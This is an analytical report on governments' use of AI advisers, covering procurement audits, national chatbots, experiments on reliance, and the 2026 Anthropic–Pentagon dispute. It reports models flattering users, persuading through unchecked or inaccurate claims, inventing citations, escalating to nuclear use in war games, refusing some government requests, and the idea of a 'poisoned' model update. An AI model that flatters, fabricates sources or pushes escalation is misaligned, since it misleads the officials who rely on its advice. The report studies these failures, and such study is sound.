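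The trade department's copy of Redbox survived. By the time i.AI retired the original, the copy had changed so much that the department renamed it DBT Assist, as Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. Instead of starting with an empty chat window, its users now choose a tool for a particular job, such as checking a paper before it goes to a minister or finding information on a company in the department's own databases. In July 2026 the department took over part of DSIT's work and changed its name, and Apolitical's *DBT Assist* describes the software as still in use. DBT Assist had much less competition than a general assistant, which had to compete with Microsoft's, because it could search the department's databases. The Soviet ministries' private systems outlasted Glushkov's national network for a similar reason.

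Closing the central Redbox saved money but removed a service that did not depend on a single model supplier. Its users could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so losing one would not have stopped the service. Copilot can also use more than one company's models, but Microsoft decides which, and Microsoft already supplies many officials with their email and word processor.

### American platforms

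The United States has also replaced an assistant built by government staff with a commercial product. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the military's unclassified network, to find out what such tools were good for. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for the whole department that started with Google's Gemini, and the Air Force wound down NIPRGPT at about the same time.

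In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, opened USAi, a platform where civilian agencies can try models from several companies. GSA controls the platform and each company controls its model, so GSA can drop a supplier without closing the service. In February 2026, GSA announced that it was dropping Anthropic from USAi after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

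### What American agencies bought and what they recorded

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines how US federal agencies buy such tools. It was published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO staff studied 13 purchases of AI at the General Services Administration and the departments of defence, homeland security and veterans affairs. They read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as Department of Commerce officials about difficulties in buying AI. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common any practice is.

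In some cases, vendors added AI tools that agencies had not asked for. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. Agencies can get new technology quickly this way, but they have probably not specified how accurate the chatbot must be, who may keep the questions people type, or what happens if its answers get worse. GAO warns that, without such terms, agencies risk unexpected costs and "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

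Agencies that know what they want can have the same trouble. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so it used an existing one, under which it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In another FEMA project, to assess disaster damage, officials had not obtained certain data rights at the start, so they could not share the results with other federal and state bodies. Officials considered this sharing essential for recovery work. In the terms of section 1, FEMA lacked part of the power to inspect its adviser in the first case and part of the power over the data in the second.

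Officials had reasons for taking these shortcuts. Senior staff at veterans affairs said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award, and by then what they were buying would no longer be new. All five agencies reported too little access to experts such as data scientists, which makes it hard to write requirements or judge a vendor's claims. One veterans affairs team struggled even to decide how to compare bids.

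The Pentagon sometimes avoids the usual purchasing rules by using "other transaction agreements", which are faster and more flexible. In July 2025 it signed these agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Air Force used a different arrangement, through the Wright Brothers Institute, to get help with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, probably NIPRGPT. GAO had earlier found that other transaction agreements risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts.

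GAO's main criticism was that agencies were not learning from one another. In April 2025 the White House budget office had told them to post what they learned about buying AI to an online repository that GSA would develop. Officials at all four agencies, including GSA, told the auditors they were not prepared to do so, because their own policies did not require anyone to collect lessons. The next agency to buy a disaster-mapping tool could therefore repeat FEMA's mistake over data rights. This finding is firmer than those about individual purchases because it concerns agency policies, not the 13 cases GAO picked. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect lessons, and all four agreed.

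Britain disclosed somewhat more. DSIT and the trade department both published descriptions of their versions of Redbox, including the names of the models, and i.AI published an article on what it had learned from building and closing the tool.

### Estonia, Ukraine and Albania

Estonia built Bürokratt, a network of chatbots for public bodies. In November 2026 the justice and digital affairs ministry rated the most widely used AI applications and put Bürokratt on its cautionary yellow list, the business newspaper Äripäev (2026) reported. Agencies may still use it, but they have to assess the risks first. The ministry put three others, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on a red list of applications that nobody in Estonia should use. Governments have a motive to call their own tools safe, so Bürokratt's yellow rating suggests that the assessors had some independence. It also shows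 that state ownership alone does not make an assistant trustworthy.

Ukraine is testing AI in a role closer to policy advice. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the Ministry of Digital Transformation has begun using AI to review government decrees. For each decree, the system produces a table that identifies who would benefit, such as the state, an industrial group or a particular company, and rates the effect on citizens and on businesses as positive, neutral or negative. The ministry hopes eventually to produce a short brief like this on every bill and cabinet decision, for the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to read before final approval. It says a human will always make the decision and that nobody can yet rely fully on the results.

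Such a table could expose a favour hidden in a long decree, but who benefits is often a matter of opinion. For example, a decree that cuts the duty on imported generators would help both hospitals and a company that sells half the country's generators. A system instructed to look for corruption may list the company first, while one instructed to look for social benefits may list the hospitals first. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore make the same decree look generous or suspicious, much as the KGB's choice of weights determined its index. If only the prime minister and the speaker receive the brief, the minister who drafted the decree may never get a chance to answer it.

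The ministry also sees a possible use in drafting budgets. An official might ask for one that achieves 2 per cent growth, keeps military spending at its present level and raises soldiers' pay. A language model can easily write a plausible budget in response. Estimating whether the growth would follow is a job for an economic model, like those Britain and the Netherlands publish, and a reader could not tell from the text alone whether anyone had run one.

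Albania has given its AI assistant a higher title than any other government has. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister who would oversee public procurement and keep corruption out of tenders. Legally the change was smaller than it sounded, because the decree appointing his government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. This at least makes a person accountable for Diella, but it also lets a single politician redirect or close a system meant to stop politicians from interfering in contracts. A company that loses a tender still needs to know who chose the criteria and who could have changed them, which it can't learn from Diella's title.

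## Experiments on officials and AI advice

An official can err by accepting AI advice when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Researchers have measured how often people make each mistake, and tested how readily models flatter, persuade or recommend force. Most participants were students or members of the public, so the results apply only indirectly to governments.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

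Both over-reliance and under-reliance on automation have contributed to deaths in war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its crews relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's computer had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification.

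Horowitz and Kahn tested this kind of decision in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

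People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But the rate includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. The participants may also have had little reason to prefer their own answers, because they were poor at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

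In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets' training may explain this difference. But they were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent, and adjusting for scores from five practice rounds may not fully account for that advantage.

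The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make this by far the more common mistake. That figure is doubtful, because it probably counts cadets who kept an answer the AI had agreed with. The cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and AI advice came with about 44 per cent of rounds, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds included it. The study counts 516 trials in which the AI supposedly contradicted the cadet's first answer, but random advice cannot have contradicted nearly every answer.

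The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, against 4.6 per cent for the other adviser, although both were wrong equally often. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of good judgement, which it usually would be outside a laboratory. In the experiment, the cadets were trusting a description, as a ministry does when it accepts a supplier's account of its own testing.

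### Civil servants and hotline staff

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that come closer to ordinary government work. Participants received a prediction about someone's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that should have made them doubt the prediction. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more than the expert, but the 605 participants in the first experiment did not.

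The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this result and tested what the researchers call selective adherence, accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this to about the same extent whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither effect, but it took place shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, when Dutch officials had good reason to be careful about ethnicity and algorithms. It is therefore uncertain whether civil servants are usually less prone to selective adherence than other people.

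The distinction matters for training staff. An official who accepts every recommendation needs to learn that the system can be wrong. One who accepts only recommendations that confirm her prejudices already disagrees with the system quite often, so a manager who counts disagreements would wrongly think her careful.

Staff can sometimes catch a system's errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-protection hotline whose staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the scores because they had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. An official who asks a language model to summarise 400 pages she has not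 read has no comparable information to check the summary against. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and that people rely on a system less blindly when they expect to be held accountable for the result.

### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with the person asking. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate answers higher when they support their own view. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them.

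Newer models still flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and rated its answers more highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its main chatbot within days because the new version flattered users too much.

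The rate may differ for policy questions, which ministers ask more often than questions about quarrels. But the finding about ratings is a problem for any government that judges an assistant by surveying its users, as Britain largely did with Copilot, because the survey could favour the assistant that agrees most.

An AI assistant's agreement is also weak evidence if it endorses most bad ideas as well as good ones. Suppose half of a minister's ideas are good, and her assistant endorses 95 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that an idea is good from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. Her staff could measure how much the assistant favours her ideas by submitting the same proposal twice, once as her favourite and once as a rival's, and comparing the replies.

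### Persuasion

A model can also change a person's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

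The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

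The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

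In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The participants were paid volunteers, and officials would probably be harder to persuade because they know more about their subject. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. Officials also have colleagues who argue back. But the fading of the persuasive effect matters less in government than in an election campaign, because a minister may sign an order the same day.

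In these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade. A government AI assistant normally has no such instruction, but whoever writes its hidden instructions could add one. A long answer full of facts may also persuade an official when nobody intended it to. A ministry could reduce this effect by asking for short answers limited to the most important claims, which staff would have time to check.

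### Invented sources

A reference has a predictable form, with a surname, a year, a title and a journal. A language model can therefore produce a plausible one as easily as any other text, whether or not the work exists.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book that did not exist. The report also cited other nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model.

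The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, but it suggests the recommendations had not depended on the references. The errors came to light only after the department had published the report, so both its checks and the firm's had missed them. Rudge could find them only because the report was public and cited people he knew. An outside reader like him would not see a confidential brief for a cabinet committee.

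A clerk can check in minutes whether a book exists, but checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer, because someone has to read the relevant pages. Software that removes nonexistent references would therefore eliminate the most embarrassing errors but leave the ones that are harder to notice.

### Crisis games

Several research teams have studied whether models would give dangerous advice in an international crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had models govern invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

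*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared how models and national-security experts played a war game between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them directly for a team's decision or had them write out the team's discussion first. These discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. A ministry should therefore be wary of using a model to stand in for a foreign government's advisers.

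The models in these two studies are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to be true.

At least one side used tactical (short-range or battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one to represent accidents.

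When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it held back while its opponents advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight and escalated much further. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in the scenario may have contributed to the difference. Still, an official who had tested the model only on questions without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

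The rules encouraged escalation. Territory went to the side that took the more forceful action, and a side won outright once it was far enough ahead. In some scenarios, a player was told that the opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons, since no real people would be harmed. No humans played, so the games cannot show whether the models were more reckless than people would be.

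### One question at a time

A different method is to ask a model for a single recommendation many times. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country the model advised. They ran each version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

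The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

This figure is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, which is the share of games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of games would include it. The method of counting may therefore explain much of the gap, and the competitive rules probably explain much of the rest.

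Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often changed its recommendation when nothing of substance had changed. They asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. The order of the options should not affect a considered judgement. An official who asks once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

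Recommendations also varied by country, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect sound knowledge of how North Korea's position differs, or a stereotype from the training data, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when given sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

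Simulations like these can show what changes a model's advice, because the researcher can alter one detail and keep the rest. They are poor at predicting how often a model would recommend something in a real crisis, where the question would be longer, the facts would be disputed and the options would not be set out in a list. They also leave out the official who receives the advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the more realistic danger is a summary that makes one option look better than it is. A defence ministry could test for this by adding a deadline or changing a country's name in its own past briefings and checking whether the summary becomes more favourable to one option.

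### Five ministries and one adviser

An error becomes more serious when several ministries make it together. Suppose five ministries each use an AI adviser that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a decision goes badly if at least three of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. If all five use the same adviser and get the same answer from it, the probability is 10 per cent. The table adds a middle case, in which half of each adviser's errors come from a blind spot that all five share.

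| | Average number of ministries wrong | At least one wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advisers | 0.5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half of errors shared | 0.5 | 28% | 5.1% |
| One shared adviser | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

A shared AI adviser makes no more mistakes on average than separate advisers would, and on most days no ministry is wrong. Sharing does little harm in decisions that each ministry takes separately, such as how to word a letter. It is dangerous when ministries are supposed to check one another. If the finance ministry uses the same model as the transport ministry, it may approve a faulty estimate for a railway because its own assistant makes the same error.

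Buying AI advisers from five companies would protect a government from shared errors less than it might expect. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance would produce a match 33 per cent of the time, since each question had three wrong options. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A likely reason is that developers train them on much of the same text.

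In the nuclear benchmark, how much the models' advice differed depended on the topic. Jensen and colleagues could statistically distinguish 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models by their answers on escalation, but none by their answers on whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons. The agreement on seeking weapons is not necessarily a shared error, because the questions have no correct answers, and with only 25 scenarios the test could have missed real differences. But a government that consulted all eight models on such a question might mistake their agreement for that of eight independent advisers.

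A shared supplier also has influence that no single ministry's adviser has. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. A small change of emphasis would reach every ministry at once, and no colleague would offer a minister a different view.

### Human advisers

Human advisers do all of this too. KGB officers in London sent Moscow the alarming reports it wanted, although they did not believe them. Forecasters at several institutions underestimated the effect of budget cuts after 2010 because they relied on similar research. Consultants could pad reference lists before language models existed.

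The experiments support much of this reply. The Dutch participants followed the human expert as readily as the algorithm. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds after advice from an AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the persuasion study, some AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Anyone who replaces an AI adviser with a person can therefore expect some of the same mistakes.

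An AI model that flatters its users can mislead many ministers at once, whereas a flattering private secretary misleads only the minister he works for. Human advisers also have reputations, so a colleague who knows that one of them always supports the defence ministry can allow for it. An official cannot learn an AI assistant's habits in the same way if the supplier may replace the model without telling her.

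A ministry can test an AI model before relying on it in ways that would not work with a civil servant. It can ask the model the same question 200 times overnight, for very little money, with the minister's preference reversed in half of the trials and no memory of earlier answers. The results apply only to the version tested, so the ministry has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

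## Supplier limits and shutdown orders in 2026

A ministry can lose access to a language model it has tested thoroughly, for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. This happened twice in 2026 to users of Anthropic's Claude models. In February the Pentagon began removing Claude because Anthropic would not allow two uses of it. That dispute was about whether a supplier may limit how a government uses its model. In June a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide, which raised the question of whether one government may cut off other governments' access to a model.

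### Claude at the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts, including three kinds of limit on Claude. First, Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, which can lead them to refuse a request. Second, its commercial models have safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Third, customers agree to a usage policy that lists prohibited uses.

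The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These prohibitions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

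For about two years the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's usage policy as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services.

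### The case for and against the two limits

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He based this on how the company's models behaved in training and testing, and said he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

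He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the phone-location records of 10,000 people. An analyst who needs an hour per person would take about six years to read them all, so in practice she reads only the records of people she already suspects. A language model could summarise all 10,000 overnight. The agency would still be acting lawfully, but the analyst's limited time would no longer restrict whose records it examines.

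The Pentagon replied that a company should not decide such things. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In public he contrasted the president and the American people with "unelected tech executives". On this view, if the law is out of date, Congress should update it, and a company that writes its own limits into a contract is making policy without having won an election. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military relies on.

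Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions at a meeting in December 2025, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. An officer with only minutes to respond to a missile cannot wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

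Both sides had a reasonable position on what the contract should allow. Contract disputes normally end with the customer buying elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The litigation concerns the actions the government took instead of simply changing suppliers.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the rest of the government from working with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile labelling the company a risk with declaring it essential.

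Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude even in its civilian business.

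### Removing Claude

Agencies that offered Claude to staff as a separate tool could block it quickly. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, planned to block it at the firewall. It was harder to find Claude in software from other companies. The State Department also told staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know what depended on Claude.

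On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, a period that would have ended on 1 September. A Mondaq guide for contractors lists 30 September as the deadline for ending all activities related to Anthropic.

The ban also covered companies' work for the Pentagon, but only "as part of the performance of the contract". Suppose a company sells the army a stock-control program, and a contracting officer has applied the ban to that contract. The table is based on the guide's explanation and on questions in The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

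| Use of Claude at the company | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| The stock-control program sends soldiers' questions to Claude | Prohibited |
| Engineers use Claude to write the program's code | Prohibited |
| Accountants who handle the army's invoices use Claude | Unclear |
| The sales team uses Claude to write to shops | Allowed |

The company must also make a "reasonable inquiry" before it tells the Pentagon that it will not use Claude on a contract. This is hard if the program includes a mapping tool from another firm, and that firm bought its search feature from a third. Code that Claude helped write is also a problem, because the finished program may contain no sign of it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do where "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded into their offerings". The National Law Review expects some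 contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe, even where the rules allow them.

Replacing Claude was possible in at least some cases. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competitor's model. But a supplier of military software would also have to repeat its tests on the new model.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of Claude during the phase-out while banning its contractors from using it. The demand is some evidence that officials did not expect sabotage. It is not conclusive, because removing a system overnight from units that rely on it could be more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

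### Two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (called the defence statute in this section), deals with the military's most sensitive computer systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Before 2026, no court had interpreted either law, and the only publicly known use of either was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, according to Lawfare.

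| | Defence statute | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
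| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Because the government had used two laws, Anthropic could win one case and still be banned. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the defence statute. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI during an armed conflict.

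### The California judgment

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Its most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The evidence contradicted this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone may use it.

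The government did not dispute these facts but argued that Anthropic might one day deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. She said Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. The defence statute requires an adversary, and in her view a supplier does not become one by being stubborn about a contract.

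The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in the law. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to the committees discussed none. The department's own rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

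Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day after the designation, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In a memo two days earlier, he had called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding weaknesses in software. Lin concluded that the designation was a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. She also held that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond before making the designation. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the 3 March determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

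Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies had taken only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. Her decision therefore bars the government from unlawfully punishing a supplier for imposing limits, but does not establish that a supplier may impose them over the government's objection.

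### Training as a limit on operations

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, began instead with the difference between limits in a contract and limits trained into the model. A model trained to refuse a request does so immediately, whereas a contract doesn't stop a soldier from typing the request and leaves the supplier able only to complain later.

The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the Supply Chain Security Act by training it not to perform certain tasks. It read the Act as covering what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system"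 might "fail to engage". Anthropic could not reach the model after delivery, but this did not matter because the limit would already be trained into it.

The opinion cited Claude's refusals of requests from government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The California judgment describes one such case in 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals on which the court relied.

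The general argument is stronger than these examples. Testing before use would catch a model that always refuses a certain task but could miss one that refuses rarely. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests to identify incoming missiles. If testers try 500 requests, the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. They would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

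But this is true of every supplier's model, including those the Pentagon kept. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not change it, because a company can sign and still train its model to refuse. The government effectively admitted this in California when it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract permitted. The majority's best reply is that a known disagreement makes a hidden limit more likely. That may justify buying from someone else, but it is a weaker reason for labelling a company a national-security risk when the company disclosed its limits and offered to leave.

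### One record, two readings

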